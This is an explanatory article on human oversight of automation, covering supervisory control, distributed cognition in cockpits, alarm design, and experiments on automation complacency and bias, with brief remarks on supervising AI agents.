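# Distributed cognition between people and software in human oversight of automated systems

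## What does a person do when overseeing an automated system?

An overseer is a person who watches an automated system that mostly runs by itself and, when it goes wrong, may correct it, stop it or take over from it. Automation here means any software or machinery that does a task a person would otherwise do. Pilots oversee autopilots, control-room staff oversee power stations, and programmers now oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, browsing the web or using other tools.

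Overseers usually monitor a process through a screen rather than directly. Sensors measure the process, software stores and compares the measurements, and the screen shows some of the results. Much of the perceiving, remembering and deciding therefore happens outside the overseer's head. Researchers who study distributed cognition treat the people, software and displays as a single system that does this mental work.

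In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor the system and intervene. By their definition, oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The EU's AI Act now requires such oversight for high-risk systems, though researchers had already studied the same problems for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production.

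### Four jobs at a methanol tank

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) put 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in charge of a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. A pump draws liquid methanol out of a storage tank, and nitrogen flows in to keep the pressure up. An automatic controller normally sets the nitrogen valve. In the easiest of the three scenarios, this controller fails after one minute, and the falling pressure sets off an alarm. The operator must switch the valve from Auto to Manual and set it to the value given in the plant's procedure. If the operator is too slow or sets the valve wrongly, air can get into the tank. The researchers rank a plant shutdown as a more serious consequence than this, and an implosion as the most serious.

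The operator's first job is monitoring, which means following the readings while nothing is wrong. Monitoring lasts a minute in this scenario but goes on for long periods in working control rooms. According to *Cognitive task analysis and workload classification*, operators must stay ready to respond at any time during those periods.

The person next has to detect that something is wrong, usually with help from software. *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries* (Balaji, Shahab and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated reactor and distillation column with eleven process variables. When a variable left its normal range, the operator heard a beep, the variable's label turned from black to red, and a list at the bottom of the screen showed whether the value was too high or too low.

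Diagnosing is a separate job because the operator can know that the pressure is low without knowing why. In the second scenario of Amazu and colleagues, the same low-pressure alarm sounds, but this time the main nitrogen supply has failed. The operator must switch to a backup supply and, because the backup starts slowly, hold back the pump in the meantime. An operator who assumed that every low-pressure alarm meant a failed controller would adjust a valve with little or no nitrogen behind it.

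The last job is to intervene, which often overlaps with diagnosis because a small intervention can test an idea about the cause. Balaji and colleagues built a computer model of a control-room operator and compared its simulated eye movements with those of ten people. The simulated operator looks at the alarm list, opens a graph of the variable's recent history, searches memory for a similar disturbance, moves a valve slightly, waits, and revises the plan if the variable does not return to normal. A person at the same simulator has two minutes to do all this before the process shuts down automatically.

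Some interventions only delay the effects of a fault until it can be repaired. In the third scenario at the formaldehyde plant, a cooling-water fault threatens to overheat the reactor, and only a worker out in the plant can repair the fault. The control-room operator must keep the reactor from overheating until the eighteenth minute, when the researchers assumed the repair would be done.

The simulator's log recorded when each operator took manual control, when the valve was last adjusted and when the alarm cleared, but not when the operator diagnosed the problem. Amazu and colleagues had to infer diagnosis from indirect signs. For instance, an operator who opened many screens when the task needed one probably had poor situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and expecting what comes next. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces the formal definition to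 a 1995 paper by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. At the methanol tank, an operator with good situation awareness sees the pressure falling, understands that too little nitrogen is replacing the methanol, and expects a shutdown unless something changes. An operator can also see the pressure falling without understanding why or expecting the shutdown.

### Supervisory control

The operator in this example does not normally touch the valve. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) describe in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council. In their description, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then, and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. Closing the loop means measuring the process, acting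 on it, and measuring again to see the effect. At the tank, the controller repeatedly reads the pressure and moves the nitrogen valve without waiting for a person's approval.

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reverses the closing doors.

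They divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. In *Automation*, Sheridan later listed diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. The four jobs at the tank are the middle of this longer cycle. Somebody has chosen the target pressure and the point at which the alarm sounds before the shift, and somebody may change them afterwards based on what happened.

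*OperAItor* (2026), which proposes AI agents for running chemical plants, describes how the work is divided between automated systems and a human operator. Ordinary process control keeps the plant steady in normal operation. A separate safety system protects against specified hazards, if necessary by shutting the plant down. Neither necessarily works out the best response to a fault, so the operator has to interpret the alarms, find the cause, weigh the options and act before the safety system stops production. Amazu and colleagues add that plants typically do not automate recovery from alarms because the possible causes vary so much. The overseer's work is therefore largely what the designers could not specify in advance. AI agents of the kind *OperAItor* describes would take on this work, but a plant that used them would still need someone to oversee the agents.

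### Approving, watching and reviewing

An overseer can be involved before, during or after an action. Suppose software at the methanol tank can calculate a new setting for the nitrogen valve. It could propose the setting and wait for the operator to agree. It could apply the setting at once while the operator watches, ready to reverse it. Or it could handle the whole episode alone and leave a log for an engineer to read the next morning.

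In practice, the first two arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. A MITRE review of automation in aviation describes five levels that Endsley and Kiris distinguished in 1995. At one level, the system acts once the human concurs. At the next, it acts by itself and the human can only veto. If the operator is distracted, a system that needs approval leaves the valve where it is while the pressure keeps falling, whereas a system subject only to a veto goes ahead with its choice, right or wrong. Which of these is safer depends on whether delay or a wrong action does more damage.

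Review after the event can reveal patterns that no single episode shows, though it comes too late to save the tank. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which uses data gathered over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. Systemic oversight would address, for example, a pressure controller that drifts a little further every week.

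A person using an AI agent may approve some actions in advance, watch its plans and steps as it works, and check the finished product. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that checking the product is not enough, because an agent's mistakes can be costly or irreversible and such checks do not reliably catch them. They conclude that people must judge an agent's actions while it is running. But they also observe that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, which makes their remedy hard to carry out.

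### Which parts of the work software takes over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages that software can perform: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each to a different degree, from hardly at all to completely, so a plant does not necessarily have a single level of automation.

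At the methanol tank, gathering information is fully automatic because sensors read the pressure. Analysis is partly automatic, since software compares the reading with a limit and sounds the alarm, but the operator works out the cause. The operator then chooses the action, using the procedure as a guide. Carrying out the action is automatic in normal running, when the controller moves the valve, but after the fault the operator sets the valve through the screen.

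Amazu and colleagues' experiment varied automation at some stages but not others. They divided participants into four groups of 23. The first received all the alarms and used paper procedures. For the second, software filtered out non-critical alarms, which automated more of the analysis. The third also had the procedures on screen, which made actions easier to look up but did not choose one for them. The fourth also had an AI system that gave advice. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives this kind of advice at the same simulated plant. It detects a deviation and recommends specific steps and values suited to the current state of the process, so it does much of the choosing, but the person still carries out the recommendation. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues suggest that a later version could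 ask for approval and then run the recovery itself, which would automate the last stage too.

Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing it. An operator with the AI adviser has less to work out but must also judge whether the advice is right. Heavier automation can also leave people less able to cope when it fails.

### Alerts, dashboards and their errors

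Overseers get most of their information from two kinds of display, alerts and dashboards. An alert, which industry mostly calls an alarm, is a signal that software sends to call for attention, such as the low-pressure alarm at the tank. A dashboard shows several measures of a process on one screen for continuous or repeated viewing. For example, the main screen of the formaldehyde simulator shows the plant from the tank to the absorber, with buttons that open each section. Working plants have similar displays. *Distillation and Stripping purification plants for JUNO liquid scintillator* (2024) describes the controls of plants that purify liquid for a neutrino detector. One screen shows a diagram of the plant with every measured variable in real time, another graphs the history of the main variables, and lights and sounds signal when a value leaves its permitted range.

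If the nitrogen controller has failed and the alarm sounds, that is a hit. If the controller has failed and no alarm sounds, perhaps because someone set the limit too low, that is a miss. A false alarm is an alarm that sounds without a fault, for example when the pressure dips briefly in normal running and recovers by itself.

Engineers can usually reduce false alarms only by accepting more missed or late ones, and vice versa. A low-pressure alarm with a limit close to the normal pressure catches failures early but also responds to harmless dips. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* discusses "chattering" alarms, which normal fluctuations set off. Engineers can quieten them by filtering the signal or delaying the alarm, but too strong a filter or too long a delay will hide a real failure or postpone the warning.

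How often the fault occurs also matters. The base rate is the share of examined cases that contain the fault. Every run in the experiment contained a fault, so the base rate was 100 per cent and an operator who assumed trouble was always right. If the pressure controller in a working plant fails on one shift in a thousand, the base rate per shift is 0.1 per cent. Even an alarm that seldom sounds on a fault-free shift may then produce more false alarms than hits, because there are so many fault-free shifts.

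Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to intervene. The overseer can miss a fault that the software has flagged, or take over from a controller that was working correctly.

### Seeing the process through software

The operator of the methanol tank sees a pressure reading on a screen, not the methanol itself. A sensor turns the pressure into an electrical signal, a controller reads the signal, and software displays it as a number. If the sensor stuck at a normal value, the number would stay normal and no alarm would sound. Even a very attentive operator would have no reason to act unless some other reading went wrong.

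Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that the supervisor "always sees and acts through the computer". They noted that the supervisor may therefore not know whether the computer is responding to feedback from the process or just executing a command without checking the effect. A complex process has more going on at any moment than a person can take in, so designers have to select and summarise information, and the supervisor's picture of the process depends on what they chose. Gaube and colleagues make the availability of information their first condition for successful monitoring, ahead of the supervisor's ability to notice or interpret it.

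Operators can check the system without relying on the screen, but doing so is slow. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a factory where an operator and a shift supervisor run the production and storage of milk from a single control room. When the display indicates that a container is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with cleaning material. Sometimes a faulty sensor causes the display to indicate that a container is empty when there is still milk inside. To check, the operator has to leave the control room for about fifteen minutes, walk to the container, climb a ladder, open the lid and look in.

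## In what sense do people and software form one cognitive system?

The operator who climbs the ladder to look inside the milk container is comparing a sensor reading with what they can see. Overseers make many comparisons like this, usually from their seats. Researchers who study distributed cognition examine how people and equipment together carry out these comparisons and the remembering and calculating that go with them.

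The classic example of distributed cognition is an airliner cockpit. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, works out and keeps track of the speeds it needs for landing. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and pilot, drew on airline manuals and his observations of crews on more than 100 flights. His account is a deliberately simplified description of what nearly every crew does on every approach, rather than an experiment or a record of one flight.

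### From the aircraft's weight to its landing speeds

A wing shaped for fast flight cannot hold an aircraft up at low speed. Before landing, the crew extends slats from the front of the wing and flaps from the back, which enlarge the wing and let the aircraft fly more slowly. Each setting has a minimum safe speed. Below it, the aircraft is too close to a stall, in which the wing loses its lift and the aircraft drops. The crew cannot extend everything early, because fast-moving air puts heavy loads on the flaps. They must make each change of setting near a particular speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight.

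About half an hour before landing, when the crew is not yet busy, the pilot who is not flying reads the airplane's weight from the fuel panel. In Hutchins's example it is 121,600 pounds. The pilot then turns to the 122,000-pound card in a booklet of printed cards, which has one for every 2,000 pounds. The card gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with the slats and flaps in, 177 with only the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. It also gives a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees. Nobody has to calculate these speeds, because they are printed on the card for that weight.

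One pilot puts the card listing the speeds where both pilots can see it and reads them aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them. Each pilot slides four small markers, called speed bugs, to these speeds on the rim of the airspeed dial in front of them.

Ten to fifteen minutes later, the aircraft begins to slow. As the needle on the dial nears the first bug, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot moves the handle to the matching label. They can do this without reading a number.

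On the final approach, an orange marker known as the salmon bug shows the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide on that part of the dial, so if the needle points at any part of it, the aircraft is within five knots of the target. Engineers chose the width to make the bug easy to find without ever hiding more than one large tick mark. Pilots discovered for themselves that they could also use it to check the five-knot range. At 500 feet, the pilot not flying calls out the height, the difference from the target speed and the rate of descent, so the pilot flying, whose eyes are busy, can take in the speed by ear.

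A representation is anything that carries information about the process, such as a number on a screen, a spoken callout or a belief. The landing speeds pass through a series of representations: the card, the spoken numbers, the bugs on two dials, and what the pilots remember. The card stays valid for the life of the aircraft and the bug settings for one approach, while a spoken number is lost immediately unless somebody is listening.

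Hutchins calls the whole process the cockpit's memory, because the crew creates a representation, stores it in the equipment and uses it later to decide when to act. He concludes that this memory "is not made primarily of pilot memory". With speed bugs, pilots see whether a needle is close to a marker instead of remembering and comparing numbers. Hutchins therefore disagrees with other researchers who had described the bugs as memory aids, since the bugs do nothing for the pilots' own memories.

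The dial has no labels for the flap settings, so the pilots must still remember which bug goes with which setting. A passenger looking at the same dial would not know what the bugs mean.

### Which mistakes the crew can catch

The same speeds exist in several places, so the pilots can compare them. Hutchins describes checks that can expose at least five kinds of mistake.

| Mistake | What can reveal it |
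|---|---|
| A pilot opens the booklet at the wrong weight | The weight on the card differs from the weight on the fuel panel a few inches above it |
| A pilot misreads or mishears a speed, for example by swapping two digits | The other pilot hears the wrong number, or sees that it differs from the card |
| A pilot puts a bug in the wrong place | During the final checklist, both pilots compare their bugs with each other's and with the card |
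| The pilot flying calls for flaps at the wrong speed | The other pilot checks the speed before moving the handle |
| The aircraft drifts away from its approach speed | The pilot not flying calls out any difference of more than five knots |

Hutchins never saw a crew fail to work out and set the speeds, but he notes that this occasionally happens, sometimes with fatal results. He does not count how often each check catches a mistake, so his analysis shows which mistakes the crew could notice, but not how reliably it notices them.

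An error in the weight on the fuel panel would be much harder to catch. The card, the callouts and both sets of bugs all depend on that number, so they would match one another and still be wrong. A pilot could notice the error only by using some other source, such as a rough idea of what the aircraft ought to weigh. *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow* (1999), a report Hutchins wrote for NASA, gives the general rule that people detect errors by comparing representations of the same thing that come from different sources or processes.

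### Where the system begins and ends

*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) sets out two principles. One concerns the unit of analysis, meaning what the researcher treats as a single system. The unit is whatever works together to do the job, even if it isn't all inside one person's head or in one place. For the landing speeds, the unit includes both pilots, the card and the dials. For another question, such as how a pilot keeps a number in mind while reaching for a speed bug, one person may be the right unit.

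Their other principle widens the range of mechanisms that can count as part of a cognitive process. Traditional cognitive science looks for symbols that a person manipulates mentally. Hollan and colleagues also include handling objects and passing information between people. In their view, objects can change how people do a job as well as give them extra storage. The bugs, for example, turn arithmetic into a judgement of distance.

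Cognitive work can also spread over time. The crew works out the speeds while it has time to spare, then uses them when it is busy. Similarly, an engineer who chose the methanol tank's alarm limit months ago did part of the work of detecting tonight's fault, though perhaps poorly.

The airspeed dial suggests why this matters in practice. Manufacturers replaced the round dial in many cockpits with an airspeed tape, a digital scale that shows the speed accurately. According to Hutchins's NASA report, many pilots were uncomfortable with the tape but struggled to explain why. He thinks they were uncomfortable because the tape looks much the same at any speed, whereas a round dial looks different at high and low speeds, even from the corner of the eye, and always shows the aircraft's full range of speeds. Hollan and colleagues add that Boeing put a digital copy of the old dial in the 737-700,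 which kept the useful features without identifying them. This evidence comes from observation and pilots' complaints, not from a controlled comparison of the two displays.

### Keeping control together

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study how people work with machines, began with control rather than the flow of information. Their 2005 book, as summarised in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), calls a system cognitive if it can use experience to change its behaviour and so reach its goals, which include keeping order despite disturbances. A person is such a system, and a machine can be one. A joint cognitive system is people and machines treated as one unit that pursues a goal and adapts to keep control of a process.

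At the methanol tank, Hutchins would follow the pressure reading from the sensor to the screen and on to the operator. Hollnagel and Woods would ask whether the operator and the software together can keep the pressure within limits when the nitrogen supply fails.

By that standard, a machine that performs well on its own may still be poor to work with. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, imagines a computer consultant whose designers care mainly about how often its solutions are right. The user enters data, receives a solution, and accepts or rejects it. Woods points out that the user's real job is now to filter out the bad solutions, and that the designers have done nothing to make this easier. In an example he borrows from circuit design, a program lays out a circuit but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to finish the job does not know why the program put things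 where it did, and so has to think through the whole problem again.

The user of such a consultant is also responsible for the result but has little real power over it. If wrongly overruling the computer would have serious consequences, the user may never overrule it. Other users may find reasons to reject all its advice. Woods calls this the responsibility/authority double-bind.

To find out what good advice looks like, Woods turned to studies of human advisers who helped university computer users. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought about them and announced an answer. This usually solved a problem, but often not the one the user had. In the better sessions, the adviser and user worked out together what the problem was. Woods concludes that software should give warnings and reminders, point out likely side effects, and leave the user in charge.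 The analogy with human advisers is reasonable, since the user of a program can misdescribe a problem just as easily.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, say that designers must make automation observable and directable from the start. Observable means that people can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, and directable means that they can easily redirect it when they see a need. Christoffersen and Woods count predictability as part of observability, although it is sometimes treated as a separate requirement.

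The autopilot modes in Hutchins's NASA report show how automation can fall short. If air traffic control asks a crew to descend faster, extending the speed brakes will speed up the descent in one mode and slow it in another. Adding thrust has the reverse effects. A light on the button for one family of modes may mean only that the mode is ready to engage, so the pilot has to look elsewhere to see which mode is in control, and then check two computer pages to find its targets. All the information is available, and the pilot can redirect the aircraft at any time, but to predict what it will do, the pilot has to reason through several steps, starting from an abbreviation.

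Harris (2013), in *Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations*, calls automation "strong and silent" when it seems to follow its own course and gives its human manager little information. He adds that the crew needs to know what a machine is doing but not necessarily how. Making automation observable is therefore a smaller task than explaining everything about how it works.

### Does the system literally think?

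Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the equipment is literally part of somebody's thinking, or whether the whole system thinks. Both are much stronger claims than saying that the crew and its equipment are a useful unit to study.

The philosopher Andy Clark argued that a notebook could become part of a person's mind if the person relied on it in the right way. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa mock this idea by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and they attribute to Clark the answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. They reply that being connected to a thing does not make something part of it. For example, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are connected to the muscle but are not part of it.

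They also ask what makes a process cognitive, and propose that thought must involve meaning that does not come from social convention. The figure "227" on a speed card means something only because people have agreed how to write numbers, but on their view a pilot's thought about 227 knots does not get its meaning from any such agreement. They add that the brain works in a limited number of ways, whereas tools can work in any way. They doubt that one science could cover brains together with string, rocks and DVD players.

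Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that nobody believes the pencil itself thinks. He replaces the pencil in Adams and Aizawa's question with a single nerve cell in a monkey's brain, and asks why the cell thought there was a spiral in front of it. A nerve cell does not think either, but it is part of a system that does. He also imagines Martians who can store pictures of text in their heads and read them later. He argues that we would surely call this memory, even though the meaning of the stored words is purely conventional.

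Clark's reply answers the joke about the pencil but leaves open how close a connection has to be. His conditions for a close enough connection are that the tool is reliably available and easy to consult, and that the person more or less automatically believes what it provides. The last condition is awkward for oversight, because a good crew checks the speed card against the fuel panel instead of automatically believing it. If we applied Clark's conditions strictly, a display would become part of an overseer's mind only when the overseer stopped questioning it, which is just when oversight is likely to fail.

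The philosopher Michael Wheeler uses a jigsaw puzzle to distinguish embedded cognition from extended cognition. On the embedded view, moving the pieces around helps a person think. On the extended view, the pieces are physically part of the thinking. Research on oversight does not have to choose between these views, because every check and every mistake in the cockpit works the same way on either one. Hutchins sometimes goes further than the embedded view and holds that a cockpit has cognitive properties of its own. But the property that matters here is that the cockpit can retain a speed that both pilots have forgotten, and one can accept that without believing that the cockpit has a mind.

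### Responsibility and understanding

The anthropologist Bonnie Nardi raises a more practical objection in *Concepts of Cognition and Consciousness*. Hutchins's study of navigation on a US Navy ship describes sailors and instruments in the same terms. Nardi replies that a tool "bears information but it does not think". She holds that thinking involves awareness and judgement, and she sees no evidence that the navigation team had any beyond those of its members. She considers what Hutchins calls the group's cognition to be just a division of labour.

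Nardi's worry is partly about blame. Hutchins describes how the sailors solved a problem through small adjustments that nobody had planned, and he calls this learning by the organisation. If the adjustments had ended in disaster, we could say that the organisation had failed to learn, but Nardi would rather hear about particular people's mistakes, badly designed tools and poor communication. She also points out that people, unlike instruments, have motives and come into conflict.

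Halverson (2002), in *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition*, defends the common vocabulary as a choice of method that does not deny anyone's humanity. She shows its value with a telephone call to a company's personnel hotline, in which the caller wants to confirm that somebody works there. The call-taker, Joan, hears a social security number, repeats it, and types it into a record of the call. She then copies it from the record onto paper, which she carries to a shared terminal about three metres away because the database she needs does not run on her own computer. By following the number through these steps, Halverson shows that the hotline relies on many small memories. An analyst who looked only at Joan, or only at the database, would miss most of them.

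Halverson admits that the method leaves out emotions and other inner processes unless they show in what people do. This limits the study of oversight, because an operator's response to an alarm may not show whether they understood it. Amazu and colleagues had the same difficulty with their simulator log. Tracing information can show where a wrong number entered the system and who could have seen it, but not who should have caught it, which depends on people's duties, training and authority.

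Adams and Maher argue in *Cognitive Spread* that cognition spreads across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it represents. By that test, a person and a program would not form one cognitive system if nobody took responsibility for the program's output.

Halverson wonders how much of the success of distributed cognition comes from the theory and how much from the careful observation that goes with it. Nardi, in her response, suspects that careful observation is sometimes all that researchers need. The cockpit study gives her some support, because the discovery about the width of the salmon bug depended on knowing what pilots do. But the theory made the movement of information between people and instruments seem worth observing.

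### What a study of one person would miss

Some oversight problems appear only when researchers study several people together. Hutchins's NASA report mentions captains who found it hard to supervise their first officers' use of the flight computer. Each pilot has a separate keypad and screen, so neither can easily see what the other is doing. Researchers who tested one pilot at one screen might miss this problem.

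Automation can also remove information that nobody intended to provide. In the old Boeing 727, a wheel spun noisily whenever a pilot adjusted the trim, which keeps the aircraft balanced. The other pilot could hear the adjustment without looking for it. Hutchins observes that designers have added many alarms to cockpits while removing useful sounds like this one.

Procedures can restore some of the lost information. In the late 1980s, a major airline wanted fewer aircraft to stray from their assigned altitude. Under its new procedure, one pilot sets the altitude in the autopilot's window, announces it, and keeps pointing at the window until the other pilot has read the number aloud. Hutchins counts eight opportunities to catch an error under this procedure, compared with four under the standard one, with no change in the equipment or in either pilot's abilities. He does not report how many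 errors the procedure prevented, and the opportunities are not equally valuable.

His rule about different sources also implies that a second overseer can add less than expected. Two pilots who both heard the altitude from air traffic control can check it against what they see through the window. But if two people in a control room read the same wrong number from the same dashboard, they have no other source to check it against, however carefully they look.

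### When the software interprets

A speed card shows the weight next to the speeds without interpreting anything, so anybody can see which weight the speeds are for. Modern software does more to interpret measurements before displaying them. In Harris's example, older jets showed how much fuel was left and how fast the engines were burning it, and the pilots had to work out how far they could fly. Newer aircraft can calculate this for them, which saves effort and removes a source of mistakes.

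Software can do calculations for a person and still leave the decision to them. Suppose an aircraft must be at a certain altitude when it reaches a certain point. In an older aircraft such as the DC-10, the pilot divides the distance by the speed to get the time, then divides the change in altitude by that time to get the rate of descent. Many Boeing cockpits show a green arc on the map where the aircraft will reach the chosen altitude, and the pilot adjusts the descent until the arc falls short of the point. Hutchins notes that the computer has no information about the altitude restriction at that point, and that the pilot does not do the arithmetic. He recommends that designers generally use automation this way, to make information easy to use rather than to make decisions for pilots.

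An overseer cannot check software's summary or recommendation if the software leaves out the readings behind it. Woods argues that people should treat the software's output as evidence, like a witness's testimony, rather than as a solution to accept or reject. He cites analyses of software and people who make decisions one after the other. These found that the pair can do better or worse than the software alone, and that the output quickly loses its value as evidence if the software is biased towards one answer, even when it detects faults well.

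AI makes the overseer's job harder because its answers can be both surprising and right. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* describes Go and chess grandmasters who could not tell, at least not in time, whether a computer's move was brilliant or a mistake. The power to approve or veto is of little use to someone in that position. The paper favours arrangements in which people and software work on the problem together. It cites a study of military transport scheduling in which the software's options were usually out of date, partly because the commander's priorities kept changing. When the planners could change the software's assumptions and add their own options, they considered a wider range than they might have thought of alone. Considering more options does not necessarily produce a better schedule, and schedule quality would need to be measured separately.

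The same issue arises with the AI adviser at the methanol plant. Suppose the nitrogen supply has failed, but the adviser mistakes this for a failed controller and recommends a new valve setting. An operator who sees only the recommendation can follow it or not, but one who also sees that no nitrogen is flowing can tell that the adviser has misdiagnosed the fault.

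## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

At the methanol plant, an operator can catch a wrong diagnosis by checking the flow reading and seeing that no nitrogen is flowing. After weeks of correct advice, the operator may stop checking. Researchers call it automation complacency when a person checks automation less than the situation calls for and so misses its failures or finds them late.

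Aviation investigators used the word "complacency" before experimenters did. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes the coding manual of NASA's incident-reporting system, which defined complacency as self-satisfaction based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition describes a state of mind, which investigators can only guess at after a crash. Parasuraman's team wanted to measure how complacency affects performance.

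### The flight-simulator experiments

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in two experiments on a simple flight simulator. The 1992 report describes the same set-up in more detail and gives results for 24 people aged 19 to 43. These 24 are probably among the 40, so the two publications should not count as separate evidence.

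Each person used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, and also pumped fuel between tanks to keep the two main tanks at a set level. Software watched four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a malfunction made a pointer drift away from the middle of its gauge. If the software caught the malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

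For some participants, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, 14 of 16 for half of them and 9 of 16 for the other half. For the remaining participants, the number alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions.

The team expected the unchanging software to cause more trouble. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that the view becomes harder to change if the device keeps behaving the same way. Someone whose software kept changing would have more reason to stay open-minded about it.

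The results fitted this prediction. In the first ten-minute block, the two groups did not differ reliably in how many of the software's failures they caught. In all eleven later blocks, the people with variable software caught more. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant-software group's rate stayed low. According to the 1993 paper, the gap became substantial at about 20 minutes.

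Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several simple explanations. Both groups had monitored the gauges well by hand. They responded equally fast and did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the people with variable software had not neglected those tasks to watch the gauges.

People whose software had constant reliability overlooked its failures about as often when it missed seven of sixteen malfunctions as when it missed two. A program that misses seven in sixteen hardly counts as automation that usually works, so its consistency may have mattered more than its quality. By contrast, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

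In the second experiment of the 1993 paper, people only had to monitor the gauges. They caught failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the software's reliability was constant or variable. So people could notice the failures, and having other work to do was part of the reason they missed them.

The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated, but also to supervise the software and catch whatever it missed. These instructions may have lowered detection overall, but they can't explain the gap between the groups because everyone received them. The failures were also far more frequent than in most real work, since even the better program failed twice every ten minutes.

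A later experiment with a similar simulator tested what happens when the automation fails only once. People doing all three jobs were worse at catching this failure than people monitoring by hand were at catching engine malfunctions. More of them caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than if it came in the last ten. People who only monitored the engine display did equally well early and late. This kind of complacency can evidently appear even when the automation fails only once.

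### Different reasons for missing the same failure

A simulator's log records a missed failure as a failure with no key press after it. The person may have been tired after a long watch, may have looked at the gauge and thought it was normal, or may have been busy managing the fuel. These causes can occur together, but they need different remedies.

The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. It can happen when a person has only one task and no automation to rely on. In the single-failure experiment, a group with a simple visual watching task also did worse in the last ten minutes. Grier et al. (2003) report that researchers long regarded such tasks as tedious but undemanding.

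People's thoughts also drift from the task over time. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) asked 16 volunteers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA to supervise an autopilot that steered an unmanned aircraft around obstacles. Each volunteer did two 50-minute sessions on separate days. The autopilot chose the wrong side of an obstacle in 7 per cent of cases in one session and 40 per cent in the other. About every two minutes, the volunteers answered a prompt on a second screen about what they had been thinking. The share of answers about something unrelated to the task, such as a memory or a recent meal, rose from 30 per cent in the first ten minutes to 47 per cent in the last ten.

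The volunteers trusted the worse autopilot less and found it more demanding, yet their minds wandered about as often with either one. The sample was small and the measure depended on people reporting their own thoughts honestly, but if the result holds up in larger groups, distrusting a machine does not keep a person's mind from wandering while watching it.

People can also miss rare targets when they are not tired. An overseer who has looked at a thousand normal gauges expects the next one to be normal, and so needs stronger evidence before calling it a fault. Grier et al. report that signals typically make up only 2 to 5 per cent of events in laboratory vigilance tasks, and the share may be lower in real work. If each shift counts as one event, the failures of a pressure controller that fails on one shift in a thousand are at least twenty times rarer than those laboratory signals. However,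 rarity does not explain the gap in the flight simulator, because people whose software had constant reliability did no better with seven malfunctions to catch in each block than with two.

The remaining cause is that people move their attention to other tasks. The best evidence is that the difference between constant and variable software disappeared when people had no other tasks. Merritt and colleagues also describe several eye-tracking studies in which people who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated task. Two other research teams moved that display to the centre of the screen, where people would see it more easily, but this did not remove the problem, which suggests that people can have a display in front of them without attending to it.

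### Following advice without checking it

The gauge software in these experiments dealt with malfunctions by itself. Software that tells a person what to do makes another kind of mistake possible, called automation bias. The person may follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the software gave no prompt (an error of omission). Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that this bias can erode people's ability to control AI systems. This matters, for instance, when a person approves an AI agent's actions.

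The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested whether people make errors of omission because of the software or would have missed the same events anyway. In their report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, 80 students used a flight simulator with a joystick task, a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the map and gauges were always right.

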